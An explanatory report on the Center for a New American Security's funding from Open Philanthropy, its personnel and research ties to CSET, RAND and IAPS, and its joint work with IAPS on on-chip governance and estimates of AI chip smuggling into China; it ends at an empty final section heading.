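# The Center for a New American Security and its ties to CSET, RAND, IAPS and the AI safety community

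## The organisations and the funder they share

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a think tank in Washington that studies defence and foreign policy. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, both former Pentagon officials, founded it in 2007. *Center for a New American Security*, a profile in the conservative Capital Research Center's InfluenceWatch database, lists 87 employees. CNAS researchers write reports, run war games, brief officials and testify before Congress, and many of them come from government or go on to jobs there. CNAS takes no positions as an institution, so its reports express only their writers' views. Since 2018 some of its researchers have written about the dangers of advanced AI, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy has paid for much of that work. Open Philanthropy has also paid for AI research at CSET, RAND and IAPS, which are often mentioned alongside CNAS.

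The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in 2019 under Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. It specialises in data. Its analysts count research papers, patents and investments, and translate Chinese policy documents. According to CSET's *Funding Policy*, the centre does not advocate for policies, though its researchers may assess which actions would promote security.

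RAND is far older and larger. It began as an Air Force research project in the 1940s and still works mainly for the government under contract. RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report total revenue of $555.7 million for the year to September 2025. Federal agencies supplied 92% of its revenue from US contracts and grants. Matheny has led RAND since July 2022.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a small, young organisation that works only on AI, covering policy and standards, international agreements, and the hardware AI runs on. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists its funders as Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (another grantmaker concerned with AI risk), allied governments and individual donors.

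The AI safety community is an informal group of researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI, including the possibility that people lose control of it. Some of them do technical work on making AI models behave as intended, and others work on laws and treaties. The community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Open Philanthropy has long been the AI safety community's biggest funder.

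### Compute, and why think tanks write about it

Much of what these organisations have in common concerns chips. In AI, "compute" means the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. The most capable general-purpose models of the day, called "frontier" models, need enormous numbers of these chips, and only a handful of companies can design or make them. That makes chips much easier to count, track and withhold than the other ingredients of AI, such as algorithms, which anyone can copy.

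Compute governance builds on this. A government that knows who holds the chips, or decides who may buy them, has some say over who can build advanced AI and how. The main tool so far is export controls, US rules that ban the sale of listed goods to certain countries or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs and enforces them. In October 2022 it restricted the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China.

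### What Open Philanthropy has given CNAS

Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, who is married to Moskovitz. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, pays out grants that Open Philanthropy's staff recommend, and both organisations publish them. These are the grants to CNAS that concern AI or dangerous technology more broadly:

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
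|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | $260,000 | Richard Danzig's manuscript and talks on technological risk |
| September 2018 | $400,352 | Further outreach by Danzig, in the US and abroad |
| – | $24,350 | Planning of possible projects on AI governance |
| October 2020 | $116,744 | Paul Scharre's projects on AI and security |
| September 2021 | $101,187 over 18 months | Working group on the risks of militarised AI |
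| July 2022 | $5,149,398 over three years | AI policy and governance |
| 2025 | $8,324,325 over three years | AI policy and governance |

That makes about $14.4 million, more than nine-tenths of it in the last two grants.

Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, had already drafted the manuscript when the first grant came. The grant paid for revising and publishing it, a workshop, and about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. According to Good Ventures' *CNAS* (2017), the funder made the grant mainly because it already broadly agreed with Danzig, for example that the national security community should think harder about accidents with increasingly sophisticated technology. It also thought that someone with his background would communicate the message well. The manuscript was published as "Technology Roulette", which Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security*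 (2018) describes as a report on managing the risk of losing control of advanced technology.

The next three grants were small. Open Philanthropy gave CNAS the $24,350 to explore possible work on AI governance. The October 2020 grant supported the work of Scharre, who is now CNAS's executive vice president. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* (2021) explains that the working group was to bring together experts from the US, Russia, China and Europe to look for confidence-building measures, which are steps that make states less likely to blunder into a conflict by misreading each other.

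The next two grants were much larger. Open Philanthropy first listed the July 2022 grant at $4,816,710. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* (2022) gives the higher figure, with a note that the amount changed in April 2024. Good Ventures describes the largest grant as a follow-on to that one, and InfluenceWatch dates it to 2025. The stated purpose of both grants is work on AI policy and governance, and neither is tied to a named report or person, which leaves CNAS to choose the projects.

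Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away, granted CNAS $156,770 to improve how the US government detects and responds to dangerous AI. The charity's *Center for a New American Security's project on threat detection and response* argues that many people work on keeping misaligned systems (those whose aims depart from what people want) from being released, but far fewer work on limiting the damage if one gets out. CNAS was to look at stronger protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a safety review board that would study early "warning shots", and ways to adapt existing crisis plans to AI incidents. Founders Pledge chose CNAS partly for its access, noting that several former staff members had moved into senior national security jobs. The charity had earlier funded work on an international agreement about incidents with autonomous systems.

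### How much of CNAS that pays for

The 2025 grant comes to about $2.8 million a year. ProPublica's *Center For New American Security Inc* lists CNAS's revenue as $14.1 million and its spending as $13.8 million for the year to September 2024, so the grant would equal roughly a fifth of either.

That figure is rough, because it compares a 2025 grant with 2024 accounts and because CNAS's revenue varies widely from year to year. CNAS took in $18.7 million in fiscal 2022 and spent only $10.8 million, probably because the July 2022 grant fell in that year and charities often have to record a multi-year pledge in full when they receive it. Actual payments are steadier. Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*, which draws on tax filings, shows that Good Ventures paid CNAS $1.5 million in 2023 and $1.9 million in 2024, about 11% and 14% of CNAS's revenue in the matching fiscal years.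 The funder's share was already substantial, and the latest grant increases it.

Open Philanthropy is one of eight donors in the top band, $500,000 and above, on the list of supporters that CNAS published for October 2023 to September 2024. The others include Amazon, Microsoft, the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. Google and Eric Schmidt, its former chief executive, are in the next band down. Lockheed Martin, Boeing, RTX, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the Japanese embassy and Taiwan's representative office are further down the list. CSET also gave CNAS between $100,000 and $249,999. Open Philanthropy provides most of CSET's funding, so some of its money may also have reached CNAS through CSET.

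CNAS received $6.7 million from Pentagon contractors, $4 million from the US government and $2.8 million from foreign governments between 2019 and 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites a tracker of think-tank funding. The contractors gave an average of $1.3 million a year, a little less than Good Ventures alone gave in 2023. CNAS also took $25,000 in 2022 from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was effective altruism's best-known donor, and returned it after the exchange collapsed.

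CNAS could survive without Open Philanthropy's money, as it had been running for ten years before the first of these grants. Its AI work depends more on that money, because the grants are restricted to AI while many of the other gifts are not, and $2.8 million a year is a large sum for one subject at a centre that spends $13.8 million on everything from drones to sanctions. The totals by donor don't show how much of the AI budget this covers, though "most of it" would be a fair guess. Other funders also support the AI work. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Center for a New American Security* (2024), for instance, describes a two-year grant for work on quantum technology and AI that includes unofficial dialogues with China and Russia on military AI.

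A list of donors doesn't predict what a report will argue. CNAS receives money from both Nvidia, which loses sales when Washington tightens export controls, and Open Philanthropy, which has funded many people who want them tighter. But Responsible Statecraft (2021), the magazine of a think tank that wants a more restrained US foreign policy, charged that CNAS advances its donors' interests in the name of national security, referring to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

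CNAS has rules to guard against donor influence. It says every contribution comes with an acceptance letter under which it keeps its intellectual independence and full control over whatever the money pays for. It also says that it does not lobby, that it names its donors once a year, and that it generally turns down anonymous gifts, with occasional exceptions for individuals. These rules protect an author's conclusions but do much less to keep donors from influencing which questions get asked, since CNAS also promises to spend money as the donor wished and tells prospective corporate partners that they can "shape strategic policy conversations".

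On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon, an old patron now officially called the Department of War, moved to end many of the fellowships that send senior officers to study at outside institutions, including CNAS and Georgetown. Particle.news' *Pentagon Scraps 93 Senior Officer Fellowships, Bars Ivy League Programs for 2026–27* put the total at about 93 places at 22 institutions. The stated reasons concerned ideology on elite campuses, not AI or its funders.

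### The same funder elsewhere

CSET would not exist in its present form without Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures describes the launch grant as $55 million over five years, and another $42 million followed in 2021. Open Philanthropy is still the only donor CSET lists above $10 million. Donors in the next band, which starts at $1 million, include Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation.

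Most of the money for RAND has come as gifts that Matheny can spend at his discretion. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) lists a gift of $5.5 million in April 2023 for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. A separate $10 million for biosecurity followed in May, and Good Ventures reports another $10.5 million in October, part of it for a centre on China. Later gifts include $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, reported by Open Philanthropy; $2.5 million in May 2025, listed in Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2025); and $10 million in September 2025 for testing AI systems, listed in Longterm Wiki's *RAND* (2026). Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists nine grants from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, totalling $39.3 million.

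That is nearly three times what CNAS has received since 2017, but at just under $20 million a year, it equals only about 4% of RAND's fiscal 2024 revenue of $511 million. RAND depends more on the federal government. But most of RAND's revenue comes from contract work on questions that clients set. It received only $32.7 million in contributions that year, so Good Ventures probably supplied a large part of the money that RAND's president could direct freely.

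Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records a grant to IAPS of $11,510,081 over two years, awarded in April 2025 for general support. IAPS had already received $3.0 million in January 2024, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2024), and Good Ventures lists a further $828,049 for April 2024. IAPS therefore received more in grants over fifteen months than CNAS did over eight years, and its current grant is worth about $5.8 million a year, twice as much as CNAS's.

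### The charge that the money steers Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* called these grants a web of influence. The investigation was mostly about fellowships that place AI staff in congressional offices, but it counted the grants to RAND, CSET and CNAS as part of the same effort. It made two accusations.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on existential dangers would draw lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the talk of catastrophe "speculative science fiction".

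The other was about profit. Several people in the network favoured requiring companies to get a licence before working on advanced AI, and Raji argued that only a few firms could cope with that requirement. Two of the most likely, OpenAI and Anthropic, had close ties to the funder. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. CNAS was involved because Scharre had argued for licensing since receiving the 2020 grant.

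All four organisations responded. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that many of its grantees do not particularly share its worries about catastrophe, that claims of financial motives were "misguided", and that rules aimed at frontier models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Jeffrey Hiday of RAND said that strict guidelines keep funders from influencing its findings, and that analysts can discuss both catastrophic and present risks. Tessa Baker of CSET said the centre has full discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasise present harms. Alexa Whaley of CNAS pointed to its rule against taking institutional positions and to its broad range of funding.

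The profit charge looks like the weaker of the two. Levine and the critics disagree about whom licensing hurts, but both could be right, because a rule can cost OpenAI more money and still do more damage to a start-up. If licensing was a scheme to help Anthropic, though, it is odd that the company's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it that June because it "looks like picking winners". And $116,744 is a small sum to weigh against Scharre's career of writing on military technology.

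The charge that funding shapes which views get attention is harder to rebut, and the replies mostly don't address it. A funder can change a debate without changing anyone's conclusions, by finding people who already agree with it and paying them to write more. Washington then hears more of that view, and every author can truthfully say that no donor changed the text. Danzig's grant worked this way. Whether the effect is bad depends on whether the risks are real, which can't be determined from a list of grants.

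Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a newsletter for *Fortune*, described the influence as covert. The grants are not covert, because the funder publishes them, often with its reasons. The description fits one episode better. Politico obtained a licensing proposal that Jeff Alstott of RAND said had gone to about 40 congressional staff, with a request to keep it off the public internet. RAND said this was because the document was not final.

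The charge now comes from the political right and concerns chips rather than licensing. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows on loan to the government might be shaping policy for their organisations' funders. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) draws on documents the Examiner obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, then in the White House, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET while Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed it. Buchanan helped design the limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such controls.

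Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper conceded that ties to CSET do not mean that donors dictated anyone's opinions, and that donors often back people who already agree with them. Anthropic's letter came years after the first controls, so it is poor evidence of who originally wanted them. The funder has nonetheless responded to the appearance of a conflict. In 2025, the year Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz moved a stake in Anthropic reportedly worth $500 million into the couple's charity.

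## People who connect the organisations

CNAS also has people in common with CSET, RAND and IAPS. In AI work, most of these ties are adjunct posts, advisory seats and comments on drafts, and full-time moves are rare. Some ties are much stronger than others. Someone who moves from a full-time job at one think tank to a job at another brings knowledge, contacts and habits of thought. An adjunct fellow, a part-time or unpaid affiliate who usually has a main job elsewhere, is more loosely attached. A seat on an advisory group might take a few days a year, and commenting on a draft might take an afternoon.

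### The AI Task Force and its successor

CNAS's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* describes a group of former officials, executives and academics who met from 2018 to 2023 to consider how the United States should respond to the security problems AI raises. CNAS (2021) published a full list of members that August. The co-chairs were Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, and Sarah Sewall of IQT, which invests in technology for the intelligence agencies. In November 2023 CNAS (2023) launched a similar group, the AI Governance Forum, under Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat. Sorting the members by the employer printed next to their names gives these totals, leaving out the chairs and the task force's executive director:

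| Affiliation | Task Force, August 2021 | Forum, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 11 | 5 |
| Defence and intelligence contractors | 5 | 2 |
| Technology companies, including AI developers | 4 | 7 |
| CSET | 2 | 0 |
| RAND or IAPS | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety and governance groups | 1 | 3 |
| CNAS staff and board members | 2 | 5 |
| Consultancies and others | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 31 | 24 |

The two members from CSET were Dewey Murdick, then its director, and Tim Hwang. Jessica Cussins Newman came from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology. Miles Brundage was head of policy research at OpenAI. Jack Clark was listed under Stanford University but had by then co-founded Anthropic. Even on a generous count that treats all five as close to the AI safety community, they made up about a sixth of the task force.

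Just as many members worked for contractors: two at Booz Allen and one each at Leidos, Lockheed Martin and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Former officials are harder to count because the list gives current jobs, but at least five members had held senior government posts, including Michèle Flournoy, CNAS's co-founder, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre.

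By 2023 the forum included Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began at Oxford, and Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute. Another member was Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, who had earlier worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to CNAS's *Dr. Jess Whittlestone*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia each had a seat. Eight people, including Work and Sewall, served on both bodies. CNAS's advisers on AI had therefore moved closer to both the safety community and the industry, while CSET was no longer represented.

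Some biographies of Jason Matheny list an earlier seat on the task force. By August 2021 Matheny had left CSET for the White House, and went from there to RAND. CNAS's *Dr. Jason Matheny* lists the jobs at CSET and RAND and membership of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), but no role at CNAS. Congress set up the commission in 2018, and Work was its vice-chair. NSCAI's *Staff List* includes Scharre and Shanahan as contributors, as well as Elsa Kania and Brendan McCord, two of the task force's three researchers. Matheny and the CNAS group would therefore have had plenty of reason to know each other even if no private funder had supported either.

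### Careers and adjunct posts

CSET shares the most people with CNAS. Kania was a research fellow at CSET and an adjunct fellow at CNAS, according to CSET's *Elsa Kania*. Rita Konaev, the task force's other researcher, appears on the 2021 list under CNAS but also worked at CSET. Ryan Fedasiuk was a research analyst at CSET before becoming an adjunct fellow at CNAS. Fedasiuk then advised the State Department on Chinese technology under a CSET-sponsored fellowship, according to CNAS's *Ryan Fedasiuk*. It is unusual for one person to be tied to two think tanks and a government department at once, although CSET's *Ryan Fedasiuk* lists the CNAS post as "on leave".

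These ties are now mostly historical. CSET lists Kania and Fedasiuk as alumni, and its current staff list, *Our Team*, does not include Konaev, Murdick or Hwang. CSET's executive director is now Helen Toner, who once worked at Open Philanthropy.

Tim Fist's career connects CNAS to more of the AI safety community. Fist worked at a company that makes AI hardware, then spent about a year as a full-time fellow at CNAS. In March 2024 CNAS (2024) announced Fist's move to adjunct senior fellow. Fist is now director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that works on speeding up innovation. ITIF's *Tim Fist* still lists the CNAS post and doctoral research at Oxford on the security of AI chips. Fist is also a research affiliate of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, and MATS, a programme that trains people for AI safety research, profiles Fist as a mentor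 in *Timothy Fist*.

Caleb Withers, a CNAS research associate who used to work for the New Zealand government, has a weaker tie to the same Oxford group. The group's publications include *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026), which surveys ways to check that nobody has tampered with a chip during manufacturing. Lawfare's *Caleb Withers* page still lists CNAS as Withers's employer, so the paper looks like a collaboration rather than a sign that Withers has moved to Oxford.

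GovAI connects CNAS to RAND indirectly, through two colleagues, Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim. CNAS made Anderljung, then GovAI's head of policy, an adjunct fellow in March 2023 (CNAS 2023; GovAI, *Markus Anderljung*). Heim led GovAI's work on compute governance, then went to RAND to lead compute research at its Technology and Security Policy Center. He stayed on at GovAI as an adjunct fellow while at RAND (GovAI, *Lennart Heim*).

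None of these people moved directly between CNAS and RAND, or between CNAS and IAPS, and neither did the three people CNAS hired for its AI work in December 2025. CNAS (2025) reports that Daniel Remler came from the State Department, James Sanders from Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, and Liam Epstein from Cambridge, where Epstein had led a start-up that organised courses on AI safety and biosecurity. Two of the three had some background in or near the AI safety community. Janet Egan, deputy director of the programme they joined, came from the Australian prime minister's department.

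Moves from RAND to CNAS are ordinary outside AI. Stacie Pettyjohn and Becca Wasser both worked on war games at RAND before joining CNAS's defence programme. Washington's defence think tanks have long hired from one another, so there would be some overlap in staff even without any interest in AI safety.

### Who reads the drafts

Think-tank researchers usually thank the people who commented on their drafts, so acknowledgements are a decent record of whom they consult. Egan (2025) thanked eleven people for feedback on *Global Compute and National Security*, which Open Philanthropy funded. Three were colleagues at CNAS. Of the other eight, Heim was at RAND, Erich Grunewald and Oscar Delaney were at IAPS, and Sam Manning was at GovAI. Cullen O'Keefe worked at the Institute for Law & AI, which studies how law could reduce the risks of advanced AI. Romeo Dean had co-written *AI 2027*, a widely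 read scenario in which a race to build superhuman AI can end in human extinction. Sam Winter-Levy was at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. So at least six of the eight outside readers came from organisations or projects in or close to the AI safety community.

A second CNAS report, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (November 2025), by Egan, Michaels and Withers, shows a weaker version of the pattern. It thanks twelve people, including Joe O'Brien of IAPS, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, and Keegan McBride, an Oxford lecturer whom CNAS made an adjunct fellow in 2024. Heim, Grunewald and Delaney are not on the list. Only three names appear in both reports, and two of those, Scharre and Vivek Chilukuri, are senior CNAS staff. Both reports thank people from IAPS and the Institute for Law & AI, but not the same people. That fits an author looking for specialists in each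 subject better than it fits a fixed panel of reviewers, since the July report was about chips and the November one was about how the government should prepare for AI risks and incidents. Founders Pledge, not Open Philanthropy, paid for the second report.

An acknowledgement is weak evidence of anything more than contact. It doesn't show what a reader objected to or whether the author revised the text in response, and some of those thanked may have disliked the conclusions.

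### Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays for people with technical knowledge to work on policy in Washington. Applicants choose the executive branch, Congress or a think tank. Fellows get ten weeks of part-time remote training and help finding a host, then work full-time for one or two years. A Rutgers University notice for the group starting in 2027 lists salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000, depending on experience. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) adds that junior fellows can go only to think tanks, and that Horizon has introduced a senior level for people with about twelve or more years' experience. Horizon pays the fellows, but the host supervises and directs their work, according to an earlier call for applications that the jobs site Rise reposted.

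This effectively gives a think tank a free employee from a pool that Horizon has chosen. CSET has taken several, including the junior fellows Matthew Burtell and Thomas Woodside, according to their pages at Lawfare and FAS. RAND has hosted fellows too, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* reported in 2023. Brookings, Carnegie and the Heritage Foundation have also taken part.

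Horizon does not name CNAS as a host in its calls for applicants, but it gives only a few examples there, so CNAS may still have taken a fellow. CNAS was also absent from an earlier scheme that Open Philanthropy ran itself, whose first class of 15 included ten people at think tanks, one of them at CSET. In November 2025, however, CNAS (2025) announced the AI Policy Leadership Network, a part-time programme for experienced professionals that it runs with Horizon and the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right.

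One of Horizon's founders and its senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* recommends Horizon to donors on the grounds that every fellow had found a placement and everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service.

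Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that it is a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves fellows' work to their hosts. Both claims can be true. The fellows go to offices of both parties (nine Republican and six Democratic in Congress, by the newspaper's count), and some have published essays against the more apocalyptic arguments about AI. But a programme that seeks out people interested in AI and biotechnology will bring in many who already worry about both, even without an ideological test. Stretton's objection is stronger for fellows in congressional offices, who may help to write law, than for those at think tanks, where outside money pays for most of the staff anyway.

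### From shared people to shared views

People who sit on the same panels and read each other's drafts can still disagree, as members of the task force did. Scharre and Clark were both members in 2021, and two years later they were on opposite sides of the argument over licensing. The task force also included people from Lockheed Martin and from the Future of Life Institute, which has spent years campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons.

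Commenting on a draft is not a reliable sign of agreement either. Dean's scenario is a warning about racing to build superhuman AI. Egan's report, which Dean read in draft, recommends that the United States stay ahead at the frontier and supply more computing power to its partners.

When people with ties to the same organisations agree, those ties may not be the reason. Few people understand both AI chips and export law, so anyone writing about the two will keep encountering the same people. Fist worked on AI hardware before joining CNAS, on compute policy while there and on chip security afterwards, and seems to have brought this interest to each job. Showing that an organisation had changed someone's mind would require finding a position the person held before joining and dropped afterwards, and none of these careers offers a clear example.

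Personal ties are better evidence of access. They show who could call whom, whose work an author had probably read and where CNAS looks for recruits. They may also affect which objections an author hears before publication. Reviewers who already take catastrophic risk seriously will probably catch mistakes about chip counts or legal powers, but they are less likely to ask whether the risk deserves a report.

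## Joint research on AI chips

CNAS researchers have written with people from the other organisations more often about AI chips than about any other subject, and IAPS has been their main partner. CNAS and IAPS researchers wrote three papers together between October 2023 and June 2025, one about security features inside the chips and two about chip smuggling. CNAS has done much less with RAND and CSET.

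### Rules built into the chip

Once a chip has left the country, US officials have little idea who is using it or for what, so export controls have to cover whole countries to be effective. Such broad controls reduce American firms' sales and annoy allies. In CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne of IAPS and Fist and Withers of CNAS proposed a more selective approach called on-chip governance, which would build some of the enforcement into the chips. It has two main parts, verification and an operating licence.

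Verification lets a chip's user prove facts about the chip's work, such as how much computation a training run used. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of the chip that the owner's other software can't read or alter. This part signs a statement about the work, and a regulator who checks the signature can trust the statement without seeing the user's model or data.

The operating licence is more like a software subscription. A security module on the chip checks that the firmware (the chip's built-in software) is genuine and up to date, and that the chip has a valid licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key periodically, and if it expires, the module stops the chip from working. A government that learned of a smuggled batch could disable the chips remotely by refusing to renew their keys.

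Much of this technology already exists. iPhones use similar features to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. But commercial versions don't usually have to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. How much more protection a chip needs depends on its owner, and the authors consider three settings: minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. If the owner has little reason to cheat, a firmware update might be enough. A covertly adversarial owner wants to avoid getting caught, so it may be enough for tampering to leave permanent marks that an occasional inspection would find. An openly adversarial owner may never allow inspections, so the chip has to withstand attacks on its own.

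The authors estimated that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security in as little as 18 months or as long as four years. Four years looks like the safer estimate, because the hardest part is protecting a chip from a state that has physical possession of it. The scheme would also need a record of who owns each chip, and sometimes inspections.

Congress has since taken up the milder half of the idea. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, focuses on verifying where chips are, and its supporters stress that it involves no "kill switches". It leaves out operating licences, which are effectively kill switches. The omission is understandable, since anyone who stole the keys could shut down a customer's data centre.

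### Estimating how many chips smugglers move

Fist led the first smuggling paper, which he co-wrote with Erich Grunewald of IAPS and which built on an earlier IAPS report, according to IAPS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*. In October 2023 they forecast a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 AI chips into China in 2024 if China made a concerted effort. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and Fist (2025) put the 2024 figure between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000, about eleven times the earlier number.

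They start from four kinds of evidence. Chinese buyers have a long record of evading US controls. These buyers also have a strong motive, since developers used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models made exclusively in China by 2025. Journalists had found smugglers handling large orders. Sellers in China were openly advertising banned chips.

One of the orders, worth $120 million, was for about 2,400 H100s, Nvidia's best AI chip at the time. A broker in Malaysia helped the Chinese buyer set up a shell company there, with its own website and email address, and rented space in a data centre to fool any Nvidia inspectors. Some weeks later the chips went on to China.

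The authors looked for advertisements on Baidu Tieba, a forum, and on the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. They found 132 listings: 57 for servers, which typically hold eight chips, and 75 for single cards. Some sellers on Baidu Tieba stated their stock, which averaged about 1,200 chips for server sellers and 400 for card sellers. Multiplying these averages by the number of listings gives 98,400, presumably the source of the authors' total of around 100,000. The calculation assumes that sellers on all three sites hold as much as the few who stated a figure, that no two listings offer the same chips, and that the chips exist. Grunewald and Fist call the data "patchy and likely unreliable" and use it mainly to show that there is a market.

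Their main estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each unknown from a plausible range and calculates the result, to show how widely the results vary. The model includes two smuggling routes. In one, many small sellers get chips from resellers abroad through shell companies. In the other, a few front companies pose as cloud providers in South and Southeast Asia, buy directly from manufacturers and send some of the chips on to China.

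| Input | Low | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers in China | 38 | 150 | About 70 advertised online in mid-2024; the authors allow for roughly half or double |
| Chips per seller per month | 17 | 1,000 | Press reports of orders |
| Front companies | 1 | 10 | At most a quarter of about 40 cloud providers in four countries |
| Chips per front company per year | 10,000 | 100,000 | Few enough to avoid news coverage |
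| Share that fronts send to China | 40% | 99% | The authors' rough assumption |

The authors give a 75% chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20% chance that both routes did, and about a 5% chance that the whole framework is wrong.

The estimate depends mostly on the number of sellers and how many chips each one sells. The number of sellers is fairly well supported. *The Wall Street Journal* reported about 70 sellers and verified 25 of them, and the researchers found a similar number in their own search, though both searches covered the same online market.

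The second is much weaker. The press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected suggest an average of about 200 chips a year per seller, or 17 a month. At that rate, 70 sellers would sell 14,000 chips a year, close to the 2023 forecast. But Grunewald and Fist use 17 a month as the bottom of their range and go up to 1,000, because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. The middle of that range is about 130 a month on a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity this uncertain. At 130 chips a month each, 75 sellers would sell 117,000 a year. Most of the increase from 14,000 to 140,000 therefore comes from a judgement about how much the average seller sells.

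That judgement could be wrong in either direction. Reporters are more likely to hear about big orders, so typical dealers would be smaller than they appear in the news, but the most professional smugglers may never be reported. The authors acknowledge both problems. They add that they concentrated on how smuggling could succeed, not on how it could fail, and that they extrapolated the estimate rather than counting confirmed cases. Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful, and write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips, even though their range starts at 10,000.

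The authors also compared the smuggled chips with the other AI chips China acquired in 2024, including Huawei's Ascend chips and about a million of Nvidia's H20s, a weaker model that was then legal to export. After allowing for how efficiently developers can use each type, they estimated that smuggled chips supplied between 1% and 40% of the training compute China added to its existing stock that year, with a median of 10%. For inference, which means running finished models, the range was 1% to 30% and the median was 6%. The Huawei figures are estimates based on reports about factory output, so these shares are even less certain than the count of smuggled chips.

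### What the authors want done about it

Grunewald and Fist made six recommendations:

1. Chip companies and distributors should check buyers more thoroughly and tell BIS how they do it.
2. BIS should require a report when more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad within three months.
3. Chip designers should add location verification.
4. Intelligence agencies should map smuggling networks and pass leads to BIS.
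5. Congress should pay whistleblowers a share of the penalties, and let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf.
6. Congress should raise BIS's budget from $191 million to the $313 million that the White House had requested.

The proposals are still sound if the smuggling estimate is far too high. BIS had about $55 million a year for enforcement and one officer to cover all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and several of the proposals are ways to measure how much smuggling there is.

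Location verification has attracted the most attention. A trusted "landmark" server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within one millisecond, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. A fast enough reply to a server in Singapore therefore proves that the chip is not in China, provided the reply really came from that chip. The security features in the earlier report would help confirm that it did. The authors say companies could add location verification through a firmware update. A smuggled chip could stop replying and keep working, but BIS would then know which batch was missing and who had bought it.

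### Objections, prosecutions and the Nvidia affair

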